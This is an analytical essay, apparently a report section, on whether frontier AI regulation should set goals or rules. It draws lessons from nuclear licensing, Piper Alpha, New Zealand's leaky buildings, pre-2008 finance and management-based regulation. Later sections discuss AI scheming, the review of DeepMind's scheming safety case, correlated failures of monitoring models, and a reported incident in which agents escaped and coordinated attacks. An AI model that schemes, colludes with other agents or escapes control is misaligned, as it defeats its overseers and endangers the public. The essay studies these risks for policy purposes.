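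### A rule tied to a benchmark

If computation is a poor proxy for capability, the law could use a direct measure of capability instead. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly such a measure might have become outdated. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved its last remaining unsolved problem, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

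A legislator in July 2025 who wanted early warning of sudden jumps in capability might have written: "The developer shall notify the regulator before it releases any model that scores at least ten percentage points higher on FrontierMath Tier 4 than its previous model." With the best score then at 5%, this would have been a sensible rule. It uses a respected test, sets a threshold that anyone can check and leaves the developer free to train the model as it likes.

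Scores then rose by almost 93 points in 14 months. The rule would have worked well at first, since a rise that large has to produce notifications. But a developer whose last model scored 97.6% has only 2.4 points left to gain, so it could never trigger the duty again. It would comply with the rule without notifying the regulator, even if its next model were far more capable in mathematics and everything else.

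Changing the ten to a five, or even a three, would not repair this rule. Lawmakers can always raise a compute threshold, but a saturated test no longer distinguishes between strong models, so the law would need a different test. Drafting a rule might well take longer than its test stayed useful. The Robens committee found that factory and office regulations took five years on average. At that pace, a rule begun in July 2025 would take effect in 2030, nearly four years after Tier 4 was saturated.

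Other difficulties would have appeared sooner. Epoch revised the questions, so a statute that named the test would have had to specify an edition or let a private research group alter a legal duty. Skill at mathematics is also only loosely related to the harms that worry governments, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that wanted to avoid notification could have limited its model's mathematics training, or released several intermediate models that each gained nine points. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law on this kind of problem with proxies, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

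A duty written in the style of a nuclear licence would require the developer to "make and implement adequate arrangements for detecting significant increases in capability before release". The developer would have to replace Tier 4 once it stopped being informative, and the regulator could object if the developer did not. This wording would not have needed to change during the 14 months. But unlike the benchmark rule, it would not have specified which increases were significant.

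### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) give the fullest argument for starting frontier AI regulation with goals. In their plan, lawmakers would begin with high-level principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Most requirements would stay fairly abstract even in voluntary industry standards, because a premature standard can target the wrong things just as a premature law can. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as a list of facts that developers must report about their models.

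The plan includes close oversight from the start. Regulators would need powers to obtain information and to correct practices that violate the principles. Developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent outsiders would test models for dangerous capabilities and check that developers had followed their own policies. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. As good practice emerged, the regime would probably become more rule-based.

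Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if some of them are wrong. Sorting the assumptions by subject shows how much of the argument really depends on speed:

| Assumption | Main reason given | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing rapidly | The law has to adapt as the risks change | Speed and ignorance |
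| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Tests for dangerous capabilities have no settled best practice | Ignorance |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | They employ leading researchers and have full access to their models | Who knows most |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Market pressure leads them to underinvest in safety | Incentives |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Much of the expertise is in private companies | Ignorance |
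| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write detailed rules | Judging a practice is much easier than specifying one | Ignorance |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | They are few and very rich | Resources |

Only the first assumption is directly about speed. Most of the others concern what regulators, developers or both do not know. Rapid progress helps to keep them ignorant, but either can exist without the other. If researchers found a safety technique that worked reliably on every new model, lawmakers could require it by name however fast capabilities grew. Regulators would still not know which of today's practices work if progress stopped tomorrow, and principles would make sense until they found out.

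Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about incentives could favour either principles or rules. A developer that cuts corners cannot be trusted to interpret a principle honestly, but it will also look for loopholes in a rule. They conclude that such a developer needs close supervision under either approach.

Their plan also depends on safety practices becoming stable. A requirement can become a rule only when people have agreed what works, and agreement takes time. If each generation of models made the last generation's safeguards obsolete, the regime could remain at the principles stage indefinitely. According to Schuett and colleagues, American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and loosening them from the 1990s, after they had proved burdensome without preventing the Three Mile Island accident. They caution that American nuclear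 regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less.

Schuett and colleagues would prefer more rules if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could invent safeguards as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a leading aim. They did not think these conditions generally held, but they found that the right level of detail varied across the nine safety practices they examined.

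### When nobody knows what is adequate

If no expert can say which safeguards would contain a dangerous model, a duty to have "adequate" safeguards gives developers no more guidance than a rule that lists the wrong ones. ONR's inspectors can draw on decades of relevant good practice, but frontier AI has much less of it. Diver warns that a vague standard can seem to match the policy perfectly yet cover too much or too little in practice, because people misinterpret it. In his terms, a clearer rule replaces these errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification.

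Courts and regulators usually clarify a broad duty over time, so the tenth company to ask what is adequate can learn from the first nine answers. If capabilities double in the meantime, those answers may be no guide. Fast change therefore makes both goals and rules more expensive, and Kaplow's comparison depends on which expense grows more. Goals still have one advantage, because an obsolete decision about one developer does not bind the others, as an obsolete rule would until someone repealed it.

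Lawmakers can also choose vague wording for reasons unrelated to its merits. Diver notes that open-ended wording becomes more attractive when more people have to agree on a text and their values differ more, because it lets them leave the argument to somebody else. A parliament that could not agree on how much AI risk to accept might require only "adequate" safety measures and defend the wording as flexible.

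Toner and Fist suggested a partial solution in 2023. They thought it premature to write particular tests for dangerous capabilities into law, because no agreed set existed. They proposed that the law first require developers to report the tests they already run, and later require the ones that work. A reporting duty can be precise even when no one knows which tests to require, and it gives the regulator evidence for judging adequacy in the meantime.

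### Updating rules by delegated power

Another objection is that rules need not be hard to change. A legislature can put the principle in a statute and give ministers or an agency power to set the numbers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that American agencies can usually update a definition far more easily than Congress can, and often know more about the subject, although their rules are more open to challenge in court. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, and would have kept the original figure if the agency did nothing.

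The EU has tried this idea in the AI Act, which requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do so by delegated act, without waiting for a new statute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which officially explains the rule, describes 10<sup>25</sup> as an "initial" threshold and gives algorithmic improvement as a reason to adjust it.

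By July 2025, many saw the threshold as outdated. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. Nine months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The duties were due to become enforceable that August. According to the National Law Review, an EU package that amended other parts of the Act in 2026 did not change their timetable.

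The delay does not prove that delegated powers are useless, since the Commission had the legal means to act and may have hesitated for political reasons. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between adapting the law and keeping it predictable, and companies had planned around the existing number. But most regulators with this power would face the same pressures. Officials also need to decide on the new number, which depends on whether they want to catch the leaders or everything above a level of risk. British experience is no more encouraging, since ministers also used delegated powers to make the factory regulations whose slowness the Robens committee complained about.

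Schuett and colleagues treat ease of updating as one test of who should set a requirement. A number that may need to change every year belongs in regulations or guidance, if it is needed at all, and a statute should contain only what can remain unchanged. This makes obsolete rules less of a problem, but someone must still notice that the number is wrong and be willing to change it.

### Slow innovation at British nuclear sites

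Supporters of goals also expect companies to find better and cheaper methods if the law leaves them free to do so. British nuclear operators have had that freedom for decades, and many have used it cautiously. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) found that the sector had tried to benefit from advanced materials and manufacturing, but had been slow to adopt digital control systems, robotics and artificial intelligence, and in some cases had resisted new technology.

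One operator told Fingleton's taskforce that it had decided against modular manufacturing, in which a factory builds large sections of a plant for assembly on site. The method could have saved substantial time and money, but the operator said that changing an existing design carried risk and that it believed the regulator would not have liked the change. When the taskforce raised this example with the regulator, the regulator said that nobody had asked about it.

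This is a single anecdote, and the Review names neither the operator nor the project. The operator might have rejected the method anyway because of the design risk. Its legal position was also better than it would have been under a prescriptive code that required the traditional method, because it could have started by talking to the regulator instead of needing an amendment to the code. Still, the story shows how a company can lose the benefit of a goal by guessing what the regulator wants and treating the guess as a rule.

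Fingleton describes conditions that encourage such guesses. Guidance meant to help operators manage risk proportionately had become prescriptive, and operators rarely challenged the regulator because they feared delay and damage to their reputations. Many also had little financial reason to try, since much of the industry is close to a monopoly and operators gain less from saving money than competitive companies would.

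Unlike nuclear operators, frontier AI developers compete hard and release new models every few months, so they have strong reasons to look for cheaper ways of complying. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can produce too much compliance or too little, depending on a company's attitude to risk. A nuclear operator with few rivals may do more than its licence requires to avoid an argument, while an AI developer afraid of falling behind may decide that what it already does is adequate.

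## What happened when other industries chose goals or rules?

Several industries have replaced detailed rules with goals, and the results have been very different. Britain's offshore oil industry did so after its worst accident. New Zealand did so to make building cheaper and more inventive, and its builders then built tens of thousands of leaking homes. British financial regulators came to rely more on broad principles shortly before the 2008 crisis. Researchers have also compared American factories that had to write plans for controlling their risks with factories that did not have to.

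### The North Sea before and after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fires on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance.

The law at the time was largely prescriptive. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety management changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), rigid regulations applied equally to all installations, and officials enforced them by inspection. The Department of Energy was the enforcer, but it was also responsible for getting oil and gas out of the seabed quickly. The Independent reported Cullen's view that the department had held back offshore safety by "many years". It had kept to narrow rules made under a 1971 Act instead of adopting the goal-setting that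 Robens recommended.

Cullen's report came out in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that each installation's operator should submit a safety case, which the regulator had to accept before operations could begin. In a statement in Hansard (1990), a minister explained that operators would also audit their own safety management, and the regulator would review those audits. New regulations would mostly set goals, though some detailed prescriptive ones would still be necessary. Parliament gave the work to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and operators finished introducing safety cases in November 1995, according to *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* by HSE's Baily (1996).

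Britain had therefore changed its regulator as well as its style of regulation, and an agency with no interest in production might have enforced the old rules better too. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a US National Academies report, found that Britain and Norway still set some detailed rules, such as the minimum number of evacuation routes on a platform and the longest permitted shift. British regulations require only that an installation have the means for safe evacuation, but under HSE's code of practice operators should normally provide lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board, unless they can justify another standard.

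Oil and gas leaks, which the industry calls hydrocarbon releases (HCRs), are the usual sign of how close platforms come to another disaster. OEUK, the offshore trade body, publishes the official counts, most recently in *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026). The 2023 figures below come from its *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025).

| Year | All releases | Excluding those reported only under EU offshore rules | Significant | Major |
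|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85 | 62 | 21 | 0 |
| 2024 | 92 | 62 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 56 | 19 | 0 |

The total fell by 27% in 2025. Most of that fall was in leaks that companies must report under EU rules but not under British accident law. Without those, the count fell by six, and a yearly count of about 60 would typically vary by seven or eight by chance. North Sea output is also far below its peak of the 1990s and early 2000s, so longer-term comparisons need to allow for the drop in activity.

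According to OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), 2024 was the fifth consecutive year without a major release, and 2025 was the sixth. But HSE's minutes of a May 2025 committee meeting record that some significant gas releases had been downgraded because of their location or potential to escalate. At the same meeting, a union complained that maintenance was being neglected and that workers were afraid to raise concerns. OEUK's report, however, says the maintenance backlog kept shrinking in 2024.

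HSE's own assessments are mixed. It inspected 13 operators between 2022 and 2024 in a programme it started after noticing a "stagnating safety record", according to Cedrec's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme*. HSE (2025) credits the programme with major improvements, though it was judging its own work. Later that year, HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) named poor isolation as one of the main causes of releases and reported that inspectors were still finding serious failings. Isolation means sealing off equipment from oil and gas before anyone works on it, and the failure on Piper Alpha 37 years earlier was closely related.

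These figures cannot show whether goals have prevented a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen once every 30 years on average under the old rules. Even if the reforms had achieved nothing, the chance of having no such accident in the 30 years after 1995 would be about 37%. That chance would fall to 5% only over a period of about 90 years. Fatality figures have the same problem, because a few disasters account for most of the deaths.

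British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions told the National Academies committee that they believed the risk had fallen, but admitted that this was hard to measure. Norway's regulator has tried to measure it by combining gas leaks, fires, well-control problems and other incidents into a single indicator, weighted by seriousness. It estimated that the risk of a major accident had halved in about a decade. The estimate depends on the chosen weights, and Norway had been setting goals since the early 1980s, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the original change to goal-setting.

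The sociologist Charles Woolfson was more critical of the British reforms. He argued that the industry dismissed any regulation with specific targets as "old-fashioned" and used the language of goal-setting to keep a high degree of discretion for itself. His criticism is of how companies influenced the drafting, and it can be true even if the safety cases did some good.

American experience makes detailed rules harder to defend. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, under a regime of mostly detailed technical rules. The regulator had proposed requiring operators to run safety management programmes in 2006, after finding that its rules did not ensure good communication with contractors or systematic analysis of hazards, but it did not finish the new regulation until six months after the explosion. The United States and Britain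 had each suffered a catastrophe under detailed rules, though two disasters cannot show how often such rules fail.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Under the Building Act 1991, New Zealand replaced prescriptive building standards with a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government hoped innovation and efficiency in building would help the whole economy. The British trade magazine *Building* also blames the change on heavy lobbying by construction companies that wanted to cut costs and red tape.

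Builders did innovate, using new kinds of cladding, often over untreated timber frames, but in many houses rain got behind the cladding and rotted the wood. *Building* put the number of leaking homes built between 1992 and 2002 at 89,000, a quarter of all new homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the liability came to NZ$11.3 billion, about 6% of a year's national output. Other estimates went as high as NZ$33 billion, assuming 110,000 homes at an average of NZ$300,000 each. Owners, builders, councils and insurers spent years disputing who should pay.

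The government gave designers some instructions alongside the code by publishing "acceptable solutions", which were simple designs for simple buildings. Any other design was an "alternative solution", and its designer had to rely on skill and knowledge to meet the code's goals. Building Today, a New Zealand trade magazine, points out that the original document on exterior walls gave only nominal coverage to three types of cladding and effectively none to windows. Designers were therefore free to experiment with cladding and windows.

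The same magazine defends the code by saying that no leaky building complied with it. That is nearly true by definition, because a wall that lets in enough water to rot its frame has failed to perform as the code required. In practice, nobody established the breach in time. An inspector under the old standards could compare a wall with a specification as soon as it was finished, but the new code required the inspector to predict whether an unfamiliar cladding would keep out rain for decades.

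In a 2003 article, the American political scientist Peter May treated the affair as a failure of accountability. According to the Transportation Research Board's summary, he argued that the standards were so vague that regulators struggled to ensure performance. Goals were supposed to give builders freedom over methods in return for responsibility for results, but that responsibility was missing. Local councils supervised too little, and according to *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, they had weak ways of passing on what they learned. The government had also overestimated how far insurance and lawsuits would identify and price the main causes of leaks.

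Zuccollo and Hensen note that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law itself, but others point to changes that happened at the same time. Pundit's *Failing to Regulate for Death, Destruction and Waste* suggests that building technology began to change faster as the country dismantled import licensing and other conservative controls. Some of the new methods had existed since the 1970s but had been hard to use. Untreated timber made the damage worse, and the NZ Herald adds that the new claddings had been accredited in other countries but did not perform well in New Zealand's weather. A prescriptive code that allowed the same timber and cladding might have produced many of the same leaks. But it would probably have let those materials in more slowly, since somebody would have had to approve each one first.

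When New Zealand reformed its building control system in 2004, it kept the performance-based approach. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a university thesis, describes the new regime as more conservative than the previous one, which had "demonstrably failed". The government evidently thought that stricter supervision and better guidance could fix the approach without returning to the earlier prescriptive standards.

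### Financial regulation before the 2008 crisis

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British banks until 2013, had a long rulebook that opened with eleven short principles. One required a firm to take reasonable care to control its affairs responsibly, with "adequate risk management systems", which is close to the wording of a nuclear licence condition. In 2007 the FSA said it would rely more on principles and less on detailed rules, leaving firms' senior managers to decide how to achieve the outcomes it wanted.

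In September of that year Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, could no longer raise enough money, and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal review, published in March 2008, found that supervisors had engaged too little with the bank and not followed up the weaknesses in its business model. A year later the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, criticised the wider assumption that a bank's board and managers were better placed than regulators to judge its risks. Hector Sants, its chief executive, conceded that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

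These criticisms are mostly about supervision. A tougher FSA could have used the same principle against Northern Rock, by arguing that a bank which could survive only while markets kept lending to it did not have adequate risk management. But that would have been hard to argue in 2006, when the bank was growing quickly and its managers could point to good results. If a rule had required a fixed minimum of cash and easily sold assets, supervisors would not have needed to make that argument.

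Fixed rules did not do well in the crisis either. Detailed international formulas largely determined how much capital banks had to hold, and the amount proved too low. American firms failed under a system reputed to have more detailed rules than Britain's. In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), the legal scholar Julia Black wrote that the reputation of principles had taken "a severe battering", but that detailed rules "did not fare much better". She still thought the failure of principles deserved more attention, because their supporters had always expected detailed rules to fail.

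*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) identified some of the dangers before the worst of the crisis. It described seven paradoxes, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. For example, principles let a company choose how to comply, but a nervous company may copy its rivals or treat every piece of guidance as binding. British nuclear operators who guess what ONR wants do something similar. Principles also need enforcement to be credible, but companies will demand detailed rules if the regulator punishes them under interpretations they could not have foreseen.

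The paradox of trust is the most serious for a new regulator. Principles can help regulators and companies trust each other, but they work well only if some trust already exists. The North Sea regulators told the National Academies committee that goal-setting regulation depended on collaboration between companies, unions and officials. In finance, close relations between supervisors and banks did not lead supervisors to ask harder questions.

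Black also distinguished the wording of a rulebook from the way a regulator behaves. A regulator can have principles on paper while its staff enforce guidance line by line, or it can have a detailed rulebook but supervise firms according to the rules' general purposes. Comparing two countries' statutes may therefore reveal little about how differently they regulate.

### Statistical studies of management-based regulation

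Case histories are a poor sample because they usually begin with a disaster. Researchers can learn more from duties that apply to thousands of sites and are meant to reduce harms frequent enough to count. Most research on such duties concerns management-based regulation in the United States.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out when this approach should work better than the alternatives. They asked how cheaply a government can measure the results it wants, and how similar companies are to one another and over time. If results are cheap to measure, the government can require a result. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can find a good method and require everyone to use it. Their analysis gives four combinations:

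| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Required methods or required results | Required results |
| **Results costly to measure** | Required methods | Required planning and management |

Coglianese and Lazer count technological change as a form of variety, so an industry with a few similar companies can still belong in the right-hand column if its methods change quickly. They also point out that in the bottom-right cell, where a government can neither measure results nor specify methods, it may also struggle to tell good management from bad.

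They then looked at three American programmes. The first required food companies to identify every point in their process where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and monitor it. Officials already inspected meat plants continuously, but largely by sight and smell, which do not detect bacteria. After the change, salmonella in meat and poultry fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

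These results came despite poor compliance. Officials reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Three years into the seafood programme, most fish processors still lacked a compliant plan. Either incomplete plans did some good, or other causes account for part of the improvement. Coglianese and Lazer say that their before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

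The other two programmes show why that matters. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but federal officials adopted the planning regulation only in 1992, halfway through the period. Massachusetts made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, more than the national average. However, emissions also fell faster than average in many other New England states, including some with no comparable programme.

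Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a stronger design. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and plants in the other states served as a comparison group. She compared how releases changed over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. In an invented example, if releases fell by 25% at plants under a planning law and by 15% elsewhere, she could credit the law with only the extra ten percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of national trends, such as cheaper pollution controls.

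Bennear found that plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, even when the law prescribes neither the means nor the result. But states that chose to pass planning laws may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as stronger local pressure on polluters, and the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, cautions that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

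The benefit of management-based regulation may also fade. The National Academies committee concluded that it appears to have reduced risk in some settings, but that companies can let planning become paperwork once they have dealt with the easier problems. Offshore workers call this "pencil-whipping", and Britain's Nimrod Review found something similar in a safety case for a military aircraft. The committee also cites a study of small chemical companies that moved hazardous stock off site to get below the quantity that triggered the planning duty. Some of the stock ended up in unsafe storage, which increased the risk the law was meant to reduce. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the gains from such strategies were too small or unreliable for them to be the "mainstay" of environmental protection.

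Bennear's method would not work for catastrophes because they are too rare. Thousands of factories release chemicals every year, so a modest change shows up in the data, but a few hundred offshore platforms might go decades without an explosion. The National Academies committee of 14 specialists, which included Coglianese, studied pipelines and offshore oil in four countries and found that claims for each type of regulation were "too often anecdotal". It recommended collecting data on near misses and other warning signs, but acknowledged that these may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as legal limits.

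### Where goals did well and badly

The food and pollution programmes produced results that could be counted within a year or two. New Zealand's leaks stayed hidden inside walls while builders put up more houses of the same design. Peter Mumford, writing in the journal Policy Quarterly, proposed treating a new regulatory regime as an experiment, and asked whether this would have given early warning of the weaknesses in the 1991 system. A government could, for example, have opened up a sample of walls every year. Such checks matter more under goals than under fixed rules, because companies are trying methods with no track record.

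The quality of the inspectors matters at least as much. When the National Academies committee studied HSE's offshore division, it had about 125 staff for some 320 installations. They included specialists in wells, electrical systems and human factors. Teams usually gave notice of an inspection and spent two or three days on board. In 2015 HSE's inspections and investigations found more than 750 failures to comply, but HSE issued 35 enforcement notices and resolved the rest in other ways. HSE charged operators for its time, which helped to pay for the inspectors' expertise.

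Its American counterpart had about 120 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They typically spent a few hours at each one with a checklist, and in 2016 they issued nearly 2,400 notices. This approach suited detailed rules, but when the agency began to require safety management programmes as well, its officials found it much harder to judge whether an operator had identified all its significant hazards. Many operators had adopted standard programmes not designed for their own platforms, and seemed more interested in documenting the programmes than in using them. The agency replaced operators' self-audits with outside audits, but it lacked the expertise to accredit the auditors and left that to an industry body.

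Regulators have also disagreed about how much detail to add once a goal-setting regime is running. The US pipeline regulator began by letting companies design their own programmes for keeping pipes sound. It hoped they would become skilled at analysing risk, but they learned more slowly than it expected. It has since made the requirements more prescriptive, because some operators performed poorly and found the original wording ambiguous. It also helped to develop a simple computer program that writes plans for small companies. HSE and its Norwegian counterpart have kept such detail out of their management requirements because they fear that an operator with too many instructions will stop taking responsibility for safety.

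## Does frontier AI have what the nuclear regime relies on?

When an ONR inspector judges a licensee's arrangements adequate, most of the basis for that judgement lies outside the licence. Scientists have measured how radiation dose relates to harm, regulators have set numerical benchmarks for risk, and decades of operation have established good practice. The plant has a marked boundary and changes slowly, and the company running it had to demonstrate its competence before it got the licence. An AI regulator that borrowed the licence's wording would have much less basis for judging adequacy, although some of the gaps matter more than others.

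### Dose, harm and numerical targets

The usual estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert lets regulators convert a measured radiation dose into a risk of death. AI has no comparable unit of exposure. The nearest equivalent is a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, and nobody knows what deaths or losses to expect from a given score.

Developers and researchers have not agreed on what counts as severe harm either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties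 from a single incident.

Harm also depends on which systems a model can access. Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The mistake was ordinary, but it did great damage because the update went straight to so many machines. A less capable model with permission to change such systems could do more damage than a more capable one without it, so a scale based on capability alone would be misleading.

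A regulator could still borrow ONR's numbers. ONR's upper benchmark for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year for each site, and the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at a similar number of deaths. The problem is demonstrating that a model meets it. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, purely from a record with no accidents, a company would need about:

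3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 years of operation

Nuclear engineers cannot wait that long, so they divide an accident into steps that they can measure. In an invented example, a dangerous fault occurs once every ten years, and each of two safety barriers fails once in 100 uses. If the barriers fail independently, the yearly chance of an accident is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

About 300 failure-free tests of each barrier would support its figure. An AI developer could try the same approach by using a second model to monitor the first. But if both models were trained on similar data and always missed the same things, the second would add no protection, and the yearly chance would be 1 in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues give this tendency to fail together as one reason overseeing AI systems differs from overseeing human employees.

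Some AI failure rates are measurable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which compares AI safety cases with established practice in other industries, cites work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A test rate alone doesn't give the yearly risk, which also depends on how often similar situations arise in use. If a company's agents met 10,000 such situations a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 cases of scheming a day.

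Feakins and colleagues also point out that multiplying probability by severity fails when the harm is human extinction, because even a negligible chance then gives an infinite risk. They think the ALARP test eases the problem because it lets a company stop adding safeguards eventually. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate, including the cost of never training the model. Someone would have to put a finite value on the harm or decide without this calculation.

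The lack of numbers does not rule out goal-setting. ONR already judges nuclear security qualitatively because attackers adapt, and deliberate misuse of AI models raises the same difficulty. But for accidents and loss of control, a nuclear inspector would expect numbers and an AI inspector would have none.

### Good practice and the pace of change

In most safety-critical industries, engineers derive many safety requirements from existing regulations and standards. A carmaker, for example, can use ISO 26262, an international standard that sets how rigorous the engineering must be for each kind of hazard. Feakins and colleagues find nothing equivalent for frontier AI. Developers have defined levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards, but no industry standard supports those levels.

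An inspector would still have some existing practice to build on. Developers already test models, publish the results and limit what models will answer, and well-established computer security practices can be used to protect weights. Methods from other industries can also be applied. Barrett and colleagues used the car industry's approach, which considers how severe a harm would be, how exposed people are to it and how well anyone could control it. They concluded that DeepMind's argument needed a high level of rigour. An inspector could use this approach to decide how strong the evidence should be, but not to produce it.

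The speed of change is harder to deal with. Condition 22 of the nuclear licence requires arrangements for controlling modifications to existing plant, including documents that justify the safety of the modifications. An engineer can usually calculate how a new pump will behave before installing it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how a US government programme to build human-level AI could limit its risks, notes that new abilities can surprise developers and that catastrophic risks could arise during training or internal use, before any release.

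Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about five weeks later the company shelved an Astra launch because the model had failed its safety tests. OpenAI therefore had a point at which it could stop, and it did stop there, but the company had set that point itself, and it came only after the model had been trained.

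Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a check before training starts, in which the developer would submit a structured case that the training run was acceptably safe. The case would cover the abilities the developer expected the model to have, the developer's security and its plans for testing. This resembles the preliminary safety report that precedes construction of a British reactor. An AI developer could not describe its finished model as precisely as a utility could describe a reactor, but it could commit to running tests during training and to stopping if they produced specified results.

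A safety case for a changing product also needs an expiry date. Nuclear licensees usually review their safety cases every ten years. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an AI developer state which observations would invalidate its case, and they did not find such a statement in DeepMind's. They add that the case depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to build. One is situational awareness, a model's understanding of itself and its circumstances, which makes products more useful.

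### Sites and licensees

A nuclear licence applies to a marked area of land. Frontier training also needs land, buildings and a lot of electricity, and Belfield bases his case for borrowing from nuclear regulation mainly on this. He expected governments would need to deal with only five to ten large companies. He also found the chip supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export control has 6 to 59. Belfield warned that the comparison would weaken if better algorithms cut the computation needed or developers could spread training across many sites.

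A fence around a data centre does not contain a model the way a reactor building contains fuel, because someone who copies the weights can take them anywhere. In the OpenAI incident of summer 2026, the agents got out by themselves. Tidy (2026) reports in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* that hundreds of them found a way to communicate and then worked together on the attacks. Weeks after the incident became public, researchers were only beginning to understand its significance.

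Even in a written safety case, the boundary can be unclear. DeepMind's covered "internal deployment", and Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Chrome and Android. They also could not tell whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory that staff might attach to it. A regulator could fix much of this by requiring a precise description, which would be simple to enforce.

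Work on AI at nuclear sites shows how a clear boundary helps a safety case. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot. The British nuclear industry did not then consider AI mature enough to meet its conservative standards easily, but the paper concludes that a case is possible, partly because the robot's surroundings are well constrained. A general-purpose model that can browse the internet has no such constraint. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) gives a less favourable assessment even of nuclear uses, and predicts that traditional safety cases will have difficulty providing the certainty required.

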